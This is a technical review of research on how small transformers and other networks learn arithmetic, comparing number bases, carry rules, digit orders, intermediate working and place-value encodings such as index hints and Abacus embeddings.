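With enough training integers, networks reached full accuracy on the single step in all six bases, but in some bases they remained far below it on the long step. This suggests that carries affect how many examples a network needs, while having to find loop lengths can keep it from learning for much longer. The six bases in the single-step comparison are all even, so the results don't show how networks perform on that step in odd bases.

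In a separate sweep of 15 bases by Gomezjurado Gonzalez, accuracy on the single Collatz step after 500,000 training steps was 92% in bases 9 and 27 but 46% in base 3. In base 2 it rose to 56% and then fell to zero. However, the sweep used integers up to 10,000 and held out 5,000 of them for testing, which left only about 5,000 for training. More data might have helped the weak bases. Exact-match scoring also puts base 2 at a disadvantage, because its numerals have up to 14 digits here and every digit must be correct.

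The best bases also differ between the two tasks. Base 16 was one of the best for the long step, but on the single step the decoder-only network needed several times more integers in base 16 than in base 6. The single step requires only one bit of the ending, whether the number is even, and the last digit shows this in any even base. The rest of the step is multiplication by 3, which is easier when 3 divides the base. The long step requires many bits of the ending, so a base divisible by a high power of 2 helps more.

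Divisibility by 3 may help on the long step too. In bases 12, 20, 28, 36, 44 and 52, the last digit determines exactly the last two bits of the number. The two multiples of 3 among them, 12 and 36, scored at least 99.5%, and the other four scored between 95% and 99%. Base 24, which is divisible by both 8 and 3, did well in both studies. The problem is also mathematically connected to the numbers 2 and 3, because Stérin and Woods (2020) proved in *The Collatz process embeds a base conversion algorithm* that repeated Collatz steps can convert any number from base 3 to base 2.

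### What an untrained encoder already contains

Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tried to find out which part of the network delays learning. A common method is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's internal vectors. After 2,000 training steps in base 8, a probe could tell whether the input was even with 99.7% accuracy, but only 38% of the network's own answers were right. The network's accuracy did not jump until around step 44,000. This gap could mean that the encoder had already learned the relevant arithmetic but the decoder was not yet using it.

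But such probes also succeed on an encoder with random parameters. In an untrained copy of Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 4 and 8 with 100% accuracy. In base 8, all three remainders depend only on the last digit, and a network with random parameters preserves enough information about that digit in its vectors for a probe to recover it. Probes for the remainder after division by 16, which depends on the last two digits, also did fairly well. A successful probe for one of these remainders is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

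Moving trained parts between networks is more informative than probing them. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze a trained encoder and attached a new decoder, the network reached 70% accuracy after 24,000 steps, compared with 66,000 for a network trained from scratch. Pairing a trained decoder with a new encoder did not help, and accuracy declined during training. The trained encoder must therefore contain something that speeds up learning, even if the probes don't show what it is. Most of the remaining delay came from learning to produce the output, especially for odd inputs, which require the carry.

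### Other ways to carry

The experiments so far all used the ordinary carrying rule. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (Dawes, Segert et al., 2025) kept the base fixed and changed that rule. In ordinary base 3, counting goes 00, 01, 02, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21, 22. If one is written as 02 and each carry adds 2 to the next column, counting goes 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11. Every number still has its own numeral and addition still works, so this is another notation for the same integers. Under some other rules, the carried digit depends on which two digits are being added. For two-digit numbers, there are 3 possible rules in base 3, 16 in base 4 and 125 in base 5.

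Dawes and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on each rule, using all pairs of three-digit numbers. The network received the digits one column at a time, starting with the units, and had to remember the carry from one column to the next. With rules that always carry the same digit, including the ordinary one, it was nearly perfect on six-digit numbers and accurate on ten-digit ones. It did much worse with most rules that carry varying digits.

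Across all the rules, accuracy on six-digit numbers fell as the pattern of carries became more intricate (a rank correlation of −0.87) and as carries became more frequent (−0.66). Accuracy rose with the share of cases in which (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z) (a correlation of 0.89). A second type of recurrent network produced similar results. However, a rule that breaks this equality for longer numbers no longer represents integer addition, so part of this effect comes from the network learning a different and less regular function, rather than from notation.

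These recurrent networks could keep the carry in the internal state they update after every column. A transformer may be able to use an extra token for the same purpose. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers with a space before each digit of the answer. The model encoded the incoming carry at the space.

The ordinary carry rule had no special advantage in the recurrent networks when the digits were arbitrary symbols. Dawes and colleagues then gave similar vectors to digits that are next to each other in counting order. In base 5, the networks learned to carry 1 or 4 faster than to carry 2 or 3. When the vectors followed the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, the networks learned to carry 2 or 3 faster than 1 or 4.

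## Digit order and the direction of the carry

4999 + 5000 is 9999, and 4999 + 5001 is 10000. The two problems differ only in the last digit, but every digit of the answer changes. A model that writes the leading digit first has to output 9 or 1 depending on the units column. A model that writes the units first starts with 9 + 0 or 9 + 1 and can add any carry in the next column.

Long carry chains like the one in 4999 + 5001 are rare in random data. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, so only one column in ten passes on whatever carry it receives. In 4999 + 5001, three columns in a row sum to 9, which happens in about one random four-digit problem in a thousand. A program that looks only one column ahead, and assumes no carry whenever that column sums to 9, would still get 91% of random sums of numbers below 1,000 right. A high score on random sums is therefore weak evidence that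 a model can handle carry chains, and random training examples give it little practice with them.

### Learning three-digit addition from scratch

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, using numbers of up to three digits. They trained a decoder-only transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch, using one token per character. They reversed only the answer, so for 128 + 367 the network had to write 495 in the plain format and 594 in the reversed one.

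The training data were balanced rather than purely random. A set of 10,000 examples contained all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, and problems with zero, one, two and three carries were about equally common. This balancing improved accuracy, but the leading-digit-first network still levelled off at 85–87% with 10,000 examples. The units-first network reached 99.97%, after a sharp rise at about 2,500 examples. The one-column shortcut would score 91% on random sums, so the leading-digit-first network probably made mistakes with short carries too.

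The comparison is flawed because the reversed examples had a dollar sign at each end and the plain ones did not. Lee and colleagues had noticed that padding numbers to a fixed length helped with both digit orders, and that a single marker could replace the padding. But the missing marker can't explain much of the gap. In *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) padded all answers to four digits and still got 85.1% with the leading digit first and 99.99% with the units first.

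Lee and colleagues explain the difference with two lemmas. The first is that any algorithm that writes the digits of a sum from most to least significant must have access to all the digits of both numbers from the start. The second is that an algorithm writing them in the opposite order needs only the two input digits at each position and the carry from the previous one, as in column addition.

The model can recover the carry, which isn't written in the answer, from the previous column. A carry left that column exactly when the digit written there is smaller than the sum of the two input digits. In 128 + 367, the units sum to 15 and the written digit is 5, so there is a carry. The same test works when the input digits sum to 9, the case that makes leading-digit-first addition hard, because the written digit is 9 if no carry arrived and 0 if one did. The model therefore never has to look back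 more than one column, however many columns the carry passes through.

The lemmas are about which digits an answer depends on, and they don't prove that one order is harder to learn. To get some idea of what the networks had learned, Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of an answer with random ones and checked the next digit the network wrote. The units-first network was right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1, so it added the two input digits correctly and sometimes got the carry wrong. The leading-digit-first network, whose next digit was the units digit, was right only 50% of the time. It had apparently learned to rely on earlier digits of the answer, even though the units digit depends only on the two units digits of the input.

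To explain the sharp rise, Lee and colleagues compare learning addition to filling in a table from some of its entries. The entry in row i and column j of an addition table is i + j. This makes the table so regular (it has rank 2) that a standard algorithm can complete an n × n table from a number of entries roughly proportional to n. On two-digit addition, the algorithm and the network both started to succeed at about 1,500 examples. However, the algorithm can't fill in a row with no known entries. The units-first network stayed at 99.99% accuracy when its training data omitted 500 of the numbers below 1,000, so it must have learned something more general about digits.

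The advantage of units-first order grew with the length of the numbers. As sums went from 5 to 7 to 10 digits, the network using ordinary order, with the leading digit first, needed more and more examples, while the units-first network needed about the same number. Lee and colleagues also took networks that could already add numbers of a given length and trained them on numbers one digit longer. Units-first networks needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the new length to learn it. Networks using ordinary order needed many more, and the number rose with each added digit.

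### Writing out the carries

Another way to avoid lookahead is to write out the intermediate steps, which Lee and colleagues tried in two versions. The simplified version lists the digit and carry for each column, starting with the units, and then gives the answer in ordinary order. For 128 + 367, it lists 5 with a carry of 1, 9 with a carry of 0 and 4 with a carry of 0, followed by 495. The detailed version also includes the remaining digits and the calculation at each step.

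| Format | Examples needed for 100% accuracy | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | not reached with 10,000 | 13 |
| Reversed answer | more than 4,000 | 15 |
| Simplified working | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed working | 1,000 | 281 |

The working already contains all the digits and carries when the network starts the final answer, so the network can write the answer in ordinary order without lookahead. But the working also makes each example longer. At 281 tokens each, 1,000 detailed examples total 281,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for the simplified version. Reversing the answer needed the fewest tokens overall.

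The intermediate steps helped even when they were wrong. Lee and colleagues replaced the digits, the carries or both with random values in the simplified format, but kept the final answer correct. The network needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy. It can't have done this by following the steps, but the extra tokens may have helped by allowing more computation before the answer.

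The choice of steps mattered too. Lee and colleagues compared two detailed versions of subtraction. In the first, the model decides which number is larger and swaps them if necessary before subtracting, as people usually do. In the second, it subtracts column by column, even if the result will be negative, and corrects the total at the end. The first version did considerably worse. Most of its errors came from misjudging which number was larger, and the remaining steps were usually correct.

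### Reversing the digits for a pretrained model

These networks had never seen a number before training. A large language model has already seen a great many, nearly all in ordinary order. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which means that they continued its training on new data, with 1,000 examples in each format. The results for Davinci, the most accurate of the three in most formats, were mixed:

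| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 34% | 84.8% |
| Reversed answer | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Simplified working | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed working | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Reversing the answer more than doubled accuracy on addition but reduced it on subtraction. The two smaller versions of GPT-3 showed the same pattern at much lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to unlearn the ordinary format. In their related experiment, small networks learned four-digit addition fastest when they kept the format they had used for three-digit addition.

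Unlearning should also have hurt addition, so it can't be the whole explanation. Subtraction has its own lookahead problem when the result can be negative. The units digits are 8 and 7 in both 128 − 67 and 128 − 367, but the answers are 61 and −239. A model has to know which number is larger before it can write even the units digit, and that usually depends on the leading digits. Still, reversal helped with subtraction in small networks trained from scratch, so GPT-3's earlier training probably contributed to the harm.

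### A shorter program for units-first addition

Lee and colleagues describe units-first addition as the simpler function. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, define "simpler" specifically for transformers. They use RASP, a programming language whose basic operations match what a transformer layer can do. One kind applies a function at each position, and another selects and combines values from earlier positions. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations they expect transformers to have trouble learning, such as arithmetic on positions.

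*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training examples.

Zhou and colleagues wrote RASP-L programs for addition in both orders, so both are possible in principle. The units-first program gets the carry from the digit it has just written. The leading-digit-first program must compute the carry from all the remaining columns at once, which makes it much longer.

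They then trained decoder-only transformers on sums of two numbers, with extra symbols to help match up the digits. On random sums, networks using either digit order generalized to numbers longer than those in training. On 50-digit problems with the longest possible carry chain (a longer version of 381 + 619 = 1000), most units-first networks were almost perfect once the training numbers went beyond 40 digits, while the leading-digit-first networks failed completely. Units-first networks also learned their training task faster.

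But the leading-digit-first networks could learn long carries when the training data included more of them. Zhou and colleagues picked the length of the carry chain uniformly at random, then generated a problem containing a chain of that length. Trained on these problems, leading-digit-first networks also generalized to longer numbers with the hardest carries. On random sums, they had been able to succeed with a method that worked only for short chains. However, training on more long carries did not help in Gomezjurado Gonzalez's Collatz experiment in base 8.

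The same reasoning explains why writing out intermediate steps can help or hurt. Good intermediate steps break a loop into steps simple enough for one forward pass each. Zhou and colleagues used them to teach networks to tell whether a string of bits has an even number of ones, and networks trained on up to 40 bits were then correct on 50. In another task, finding the most common symbol in a sequence, they added intermediate steps that look natural to people but need a more complicated program than the task itself. Networks trained with these steps learned more slowly and gave fewer correct answers.

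Program length is a rough measure, because several lines may fit into one layer and there is probably no practical way to find the shortest program for a given task. Zhou and colleagues use it to predict which tasks networks will learn, and don't claim that trained networks contain these programs.

### How training can hide the hard digit

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) proposes another reason lookahead is hard to learn. During training, a language model predicts each token of an answer given all the correct earlier tokens. In some tasks, these tokens make most of the later ones easy to predict.

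Their example is a graph in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. Choosing the first step is hard because it depends on where each path ends. Given the correct first step, the model can find each later step by looking up the only edge that continues the path. It soon learns to fit these later steps this way, and they then provide no training signal for learning to plan ahead. Transformers failed even on new examples of the kind they had trained on. The task is easy to solve backwards from the goal, since only one edge leads into each point.

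Leading-digit-first addition has a similar structure. In 4999 + 5001, the answer starts with a 1 only if a carry leaves the thousands column. The digits in that column sum to 9, so if the answer starts with a 1, the column must have received a carry and its answer digit is 0. The same argument gives the next two zeros. Once the network is given the correct first digit, it can write the rest of the chain without computing where the carry started. Addition is easier than the graph task, though, because in most sums the carry depends on only one or two columns.

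### When leading-digit-first order learns faster

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Shattered Compositionality* that a network learned faster with the leading digit first than with the units first. They used the same type of network as Lee and colleagues, with the same number of parameters, but trained it to add four numbers below 1,000, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. They drew a million examples uniformly.

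They also tracked the error rate for each digit of the answer. In both orders, the network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, even though the units-first network had to write the units digit first. Networks also learned the high digits first when Zhao and colleagues reversed the inputs, used two other output orders or trained networks with up to 100 million parameters. With two other ways of encoding position, the units-first network had still not learned the units digit after two million training steps.

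During training, the units-first network behaved as if it were approximating the answer more and more closely. After one or two thousand steps, its errors ranged up to several hundred in either direction, and after about 60,000 steps they were mostly within 20. People who add column by column progress differently, because they get the exact last digits before they know the size of the answer.

Zhao and colleagues explain this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

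I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Two variables have zero mutual information when they are independent. In random sums, a single input digit gives no information about the units digit of the answer, because the other units digits can shift the result to any value. The same is true of the answer's tens and hundreds digits. But a large hundreds digit in one of the inputs makes a large total more likely, so it gives some information about the thousands digit, and training can start from that correlation.

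The lower digits of a sum are easier to predict once the carry out of their column is known. For example, when two numbers are added and one of the digits in a column is 8, the column can produce any digit, but if no carry leaves the column, it can only produce 8 or 9. Zhao and colleagues proved that the carry out of every column gives this kind of information about the column's digit. They hypothesize that the network learns the highest digit first, which gives it information about the carry out of the hundreds column, and then learns the remaining digits from highest to lowest.

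To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. In units-first order, the network then failed to learn any of the lower digits, and their error rates stayed close to the 90% expected from guessing. This is surprising, because the network writes the thousands digit last and doesn't need it for the others. The random digits might have disrupted training in some other way, so they also tried correct answers with no training signal from the thousands digit, and got the same result.

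Other tests fit the account less well. A units-first network still learned the units when the tens digit was randomized, so a network doesn't always need the next higher digit to learn a given digit. In leading-digit-first order, a network still learned the lower digits when the hundreds digit was randomized, but took about five times as long.

Multiplication by a one-digit number provides further support. The networks learned the units digit early while also learning the other digits from the most significant down. Unlike in addition, a single input digit can reveal something about the last digit of a product. If the multiplier is 5, for example, the product must end in 0 or 5.

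### Why the results differ

Lee and colleagues varied the number of addition examples up to 10,000 and measured how many the network needed, whereas Zhao and colleagues supplied a million and measured how quickly the network learned during training. A digit order could need fewer examples and still take more training steps when examples are plentiful.

Adding a single column, the step a units-first network has to learn, is also harder with four numbers. With two numbers, there are 100 possible combinations of units digits, so 10,000 examples cover each about 100 times. With four, there are 10,000 combinations, so the same number of examples covers each about once on average, and the carry can be anything from 0 to 3. This may shrink the advantage of needing only one column at a time.

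Adding four numbers requires more lookahead than adding two, so less lookahead can't be the reason. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so its outgoing carry is uncertain whenever the last digit of its own sum is 7, 8 or 9. This happens in three columns in ten, compared with one in ten for two numbers. But with three-digit numbers, there are at most three columns to consider. The networks Zhou and colleagues trained had to handle up to 45 digits, and units-first order was faster for them.

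Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on sums of two numbers and again found that the networks learned the high digits first in both orders, so this pattern doesn't depend on having four numbers. It is less clear whether leading-digit-first order would still be faster with two numbers and a million examples. The studies also sampled their examples differently, and no experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

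### Searching for the best order

Units-first order is a natural choice for addition, but the best order for other tasks may be harder to guess. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on six tasks using every possible order of the output digits, 24 for a four-digit answer and 720 for a six-digit one. One task was the old puzzle of working out how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a group from the number of heads and legs.

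| Task | First digit first | Last digit first | Best order | Accuracy of best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition | 85.1% | 99.99% | last digit first | 99.99% |
| 2-digit multiplication | 70.2% | 95.4% | tens, hundreds, units, thousands | 98.2% |
| 3-digit multiplication | 71.4% | 88.2% | tens, hundreds, thousands, units, then the two highest digits | 99.7% |
| Logarithm of a 4-digit number | 96.0% | 96.6% | first digit, then the rest from the end | 98.2% |
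| 3-digit GCD | 91.5% | 92.6% | hundreds, units, tens | 95.8% |
| Chickens and rabbits | 34.9% | 45.0% | units of both numbers, then tens of both | 92.1% |

Addition was the only task in which a standard order was best. However, Yang and colleagues compared the orders at the point where accuracy with the best one levelled off, so more training might have let some of the slower orders catch up.

Trying every order is impractical for long answers, so the paper also proposes a rule that repeatedly picks the output digit with the highest mutual information with the input and the digits already chosen. This rule gave an average accuracy of 95.0% over the six tasks, compared with 74.8% for first digit first, 86.3% for last digit first and 97.3% for the best orders.

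The rule also uses mutual information, but it uses the whole input, while Zhao and colleagues consider one input digit at a time. Since the whole input determines the answer, the rule favours output digits whose values vary the most. The leading digit of a sum of two three-digit numbers, padded to four digits, is always 0 or 1, so the rule puts it last. The networks in the other study learned this digit first. The best order for writing the digits can evidently differ from the order in which a network learns them.

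Digit order mattered less for a pretrained model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a language model specialized in mathematics, on five of the tasks together. Addition accuracy was 99.3% with the first digit first and 99.8% with the last digit first. Gaps this small mean little, because two GCD runs with the same digit order differed by 0.6 points. Only the chicken and rabbit puzzle still showed a large difference, with 84.7% accuracy for first digit first and 99.4% for the order chosen by the rule.

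Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, search for output orders that are easy to learn. They briefly train a small transformer on a mixture of many orders, keep those on which its error falls fastest, then rearrange blocks of the best orders and repeat the process. For multiplication with 20-digit answers, a search that started from partly ordered candidates found units-first order. A larger network then reached 98.2% accuracy with that order, compared with 9.7% for leading-digit-first order. Lee and colleagues had found that units-first order did little for two-digit multiplication, so its benefit may depend on the length of the numbers or the amount of training data.

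Sato and colleagues also designed six tasks in which each output depends on the one before it. In one of them, the network keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

y(i) = max(x(i) + y(i − 1), 0).

Here the dependence runs from left to right, so ordinary order should be easier and reversed order harder. With 20 outputs, ordinary order gave 99.6% accuracy and reversed order 5.6%. In the other five tasks, ordinary order gave 100% and reversed order less than 10%. Reversing the digits of a sum therefore helps because it matches the direction of the carry, not because transformers work better with reversed sequences in general.

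Accuracy can vary widely even among orders that list each value after those it depends on. Sato and colleagues tested systems of several quantities that change over time, in which each new value depends on earlier ones and many such orders are possible. In one system that used remainders after division by 19, two of these orders gave 100% accuracy and two gave 0%. In another, which combined several kinds of calculation, four such orders gave between 1.4% and 64.5%, and the automatic search found one that reached 76.1%.

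## Marking the place value of each digit

To add two numbers, a network has to match digits with the same place value. In 832 + 47, it must add the 2 to the 7 and the 3 to the 4. People line up the numbers in columns, but a transformer receives a single row of tokens, and the distance between matching digits varies from one problem to the next. With one token per digit, the units digits are three tokens apart in 832 + 47 and five apart in 832 + 4700. In ordinary order, the distance is always one more than the length of the second number. Units-first order makes it one more than the length of the first number, so the distance still varies when the digits are reversed.

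Longer numbers also put matching digits at distances that never occurred in training. If the training numbers have up to 20 digits, matching digits are at most 21 tokens apart, but in a sum of two 100-digit numbers they are 101 apart. Nevermann and Gros studied unfamiliar distances separately from unfamiliar positions. They trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed the delay while keeping the sequence at 256 tokens. With each of three position schemes, the networks did well at the trained delays and worse beyond them.

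Adding the digits is comparatively easy once the network has found the right ones, because a column has only 200 possible inputs: 100 digit pairs, each with or without an incoming carry. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on numbers of up to 10 digits and examined their mistakes on 11-digit numbers. The networks often added a neighboring digit instead of the correct one.

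### Seven ways to write 832

Nogueira and colleagues tested whether a different notation could make place value easier to find. They fine-tuned a pretrained T5 model with 220 million parameters on only 1,000 additions, and compared seven ways of writing the numbers:

| Notation | 832 becomes | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 832 | very low at 2 digits, zero from 5 digits |
| Spaced digits | 8 3 2 | falls with length, zero at 15 digits |
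| Underscores | 8_3_2 | falls with length, zero at 15 digits |
| Padded to a fixed length | 0 8 3 2 | about 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails from 20 |
| Powers of ten | 8 100 3 10 2 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |
| Powers of ten with exponents | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

In the last row, 10e2 stands for 10².

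Plain numerals did badly partly because T5's tokenizer splits them irregularly. It might split 132 into 1 and 32, but 232 into 23 and 2. Spaces between the digits fixed this and raised accuracy considerably. But the model still had to count the digits after each one to find its place value, which gets harder as numbers grow. Writing the power of ten next to each digit makes this counting unnecessary.

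Padding gives every digit a fixed position, which the model can memorize, but padding worked poorly for long numbers. Number words include place markers such as "hundred" and "thousand", which T5 had already learned in pretraining. Its pretraining data probably contained very few numbers of 20 or more digits written out in words, which may be why this notation failed on numbers that long.

The markers worked with so few examples only when the model was pretrained. When Nogueira and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on 1,000 examples with markers, it scored zero on 15-digit addition, while the pretrained model scored 99.3%. The pretrained model also scored 97.6% in base 19, which is rare in ordinary text, so it can't have relied only on memorized decimal sums.

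With 10 million examples, as noted earlier, these differences nearly disappeared, although plain numerals still had an error rate of about 2%.

### Markers missing from the training data

With markers and more training, T5 models of four sizes added numbers of up to 60 digits with at least 99.8% accuracy when they had trained on numbers of the same lengths. When Nogueira and colleagues instead trained them on up to 50 digits and tested them on 60, accuracy with the digits in ordinary order ranged from 0.4% for the smallest model to 98.8% for the largest. More data didn't help beyond a certain point. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on up to 30 digits, scored between 20% and 50% on 60-digit numbers whether it had 100,000 training examples or 10 million.

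The markers themselves caused some of the errors. In one 60-digit problem, the model trained on up to 30 digits wrote the correct markers from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped to 10e27 and continued correctly to the end. It had never written the higher markers in training, but it had written those from 10e27 down. With markers, the model doesn't have to count the digits in the question, but it still has to count down through the markers in its answer.

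Models could also do badly on numbers shorter than most of those they were trained on. A model whose training numbers nearly all had 59 or 60 digits scored 1.4% on a test that covered all lengths equally.

### Index hints

A marker such as 10e59 always stands for the same place, so a network trained on shorter numbers has no chance to learn it. Index hints avoid this by using letters that have no fixed place value. They were the extra symbols in the addition experiments by Zhou and colleagues described earlier. With index hints, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes

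a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1

Digits with the same place value have the same letter in front of them. In units-first order, the answer is b1a9. After writing the b, the network can look for the earlier b's and read the digits that follow them, 4 and 7. They add up to 11, so it writes 1. It then writes a, finds the 5 and the 3, and adds them and the carry to get 9. Even simple transformers reliably learn to find an earlier copy of a token and read what came next.

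The first letter is chosen at random for each training example, and the others follow in order. A two-digit number might be marked with r and s, for example. The network therefore trains on the whole list of letters even if all its training numbers are short.

Without hints, the networks Zhou and colleagues trained did no better than chance on problems five or more tokens longer than those in training. Only networks with hints succeeded on 50-digit numbers.

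Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined hints and units-first order with a position scheme called FIRE, which learns how much attention to give tokens at different distances. They also drew the position numbers at random from a wide range during training. Their best network, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, scored above 98% on 100-digit numbers. Without hints, networks failed on longer numbers with every position scheme tested, and two schemes, including FIRE, did poorly even on 40-digit numbers.

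But that result was the best of ten runs. Networks that differed only in their random starting parameters all learned the training lengths perfectly, yet their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. The order of the training examples also made a large difference.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues also tried writing digits of the same place value side by side, units first, so that 54 + 37 = 91 becomes 47, 53 = 19. This did not improve length generalization. The network no longer had to match digits between the two numbers, but it still had to find the right pair for each digit of the answer, and often used a neighbouring pair instead.

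### Place value inside the network

Index hints double the length of both the question and the answer, and the network has to write the hints itself. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, moved the same information from the text into the network. Their method, Abacus embeddings, counts the digits from the start of each number and adds a learned vector for that count to the digit's own embedding. They wrote all numbers in units-first order, so the count gives the place value. For 54 + 37 = 91, the position numbers are:

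| Token | 4 | 5 | + | 7 | 3 | = | 1 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All digits with the same place value now receive the same position vector, so attention can match them however far apart they are. During training, the position count starts from a random number between 1 and 100, so the network learns vectors for high positions without seeing long numbers. The random letters in index hints serve the same purpose.

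McLeish and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers on 20 million additions of numbers with up to 20 digits, using a single GPU for a day. On longer problems of up to 100 digits, a standard network with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when they also fed the input again into later layers and ran some layers more than once. The networks could add numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length. Results were similar across runs.

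Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently developed nearly the same method. When they trained one-layer networks on numbers of up to 30 digits, the median network was still more than 95% accurate at 200 digits. With training numbers of up to 160 digits, the method worked well up to 500 digits. Networks trained with their own version of index hints, without FIRE, generalized to no more than 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more.

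Cho and colleagues proved that a single layer with two attention heads can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits,

where d is the length of the network's vectors and is at least 21. A length of only 37 is enough for 1,022 digits. In a small trained network, they found two attention patterns much like those in the proof. One head attended to the two input digits for the current place. The other attended to the two input digits and the answer digit from the previous place, which together show whether there was a carry.

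They also proved that one layer with no position information must give two questions the same first answer digit if they contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. It can't distinguish 12 + 34 from 21 + 43, although the sums are 46 and 64. Index hints don't help, because a1b2 + a3b4 and a2b1 + a4b3 also contain the same tokens. To use the hints, a network must first connect each letter to the digit beside it, which takes more layers or some information about position.

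Given enough layers, however, either index hints or place-value positions can help a transformer identify which digits have the same place value and add numbers much longer than those in training. The need for hints in transformers with ordinary position schemes is therefore not evidence that neural networks in general need place value marked in the text. Nogueira and colleagues had already found signs of this in small transformers trained from scratch. The original transformer's position scheme did badly on addition, so they designed one that encodes each digit's place within its number, and it worked better.

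Other changes to the network can help. *Position as Probability* (2025) reports that a model trained on 6-digit numbers reached 100% accuracy on 50-digit addition with a method that adds fixed biases to the attention scores.

### Where place-value positions fall short

Carrying is still difficult after the digits are matched. Even with position coupling, one-layer networks generalized almost perfectly only when Cho and colleagues padded the numbers with zeros and wrote the answer starting from the units digit. Six-layer networks handled the ordinary digit order better than one-layer networks did.

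The position encoding also has to suit the task. Abacus embeddings show a digit's place within its number but not which number it belongs to. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus gave 68.6% accuracy and FIRE gave 55.3%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, Abacus gave 9.7% and FIRE gave 21.4%.

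In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) addressed a similar problem in adding many numbers. They gave each digit two positions, one for its place value and one for its number in the list, and had the network write out running totals. The median network, trained on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits, was at least 90% accurate on 30 numbers of 30 digits. Networks that wrote out the same totals but used ordinary position schemes failed on 13 numbers of 13 digits. For multiplication, which needed three positions per digit, networks trained on up to ten digits reached at least 78.55% accuracy on products of 20-digit and 15-digit numbers.

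Designing positions separately for each task isn't practical for a general language model, and McLeish and colleagues did not test Abacus embeddings on ordinary text. They found that adding Abacus to FIRE or RoPE gave better results on long additions than either scheme alone. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a general-purpose scheme that updates position information at every layer based on the text's content. After training on additions of up to 40 digits, it averaged 32.8% accuracy across the lengths tested, compared with 27.0% for FIRE. The comparison did not include Abacus, but these scores suggest that general-purpose schemes still have trouble matching digits in long numbers.

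Very small networks can fail even when only the layout changes. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written like 49+07=056. It got 92% of them right, but only 0.08% when the same sums had an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056. Simplified versions of Abacus and position coupling did not help, but this is weak evidence against the full methods because of the simplifications and because the network's vectors had only 16 numbers each. Including the new layout in training raised accuracy on it to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original layout to 59%.

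*Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) provides more direct evidence that finding the right digits is the main obstacle. It describes a four-layer transformer that receives each input number as a single vector. Before writing each digit, the transformer also receives the part of each vector for that digit's place. After training on numbers of up to 12 digits, it scored 92.5% on 20-digit numbers. When the vectors were replaced with a simple code for each digit, supplied in the same way, it scored 89.0%. Access to the right place therefore seems to have mattered more than how the vectors represented the digits.

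### Adding long numbers without markers

A different way of training can also make place markers unnecessary. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer with 14 million parameters, no index hints and no positional encoding on 2 million units-first additions of numbers with up to 16 digits. They then had the network answer 50,000 problems with 17-digit numbers and added its answers to the training data without checking them. They repeated this with numbers one digit longer each time, and the network eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

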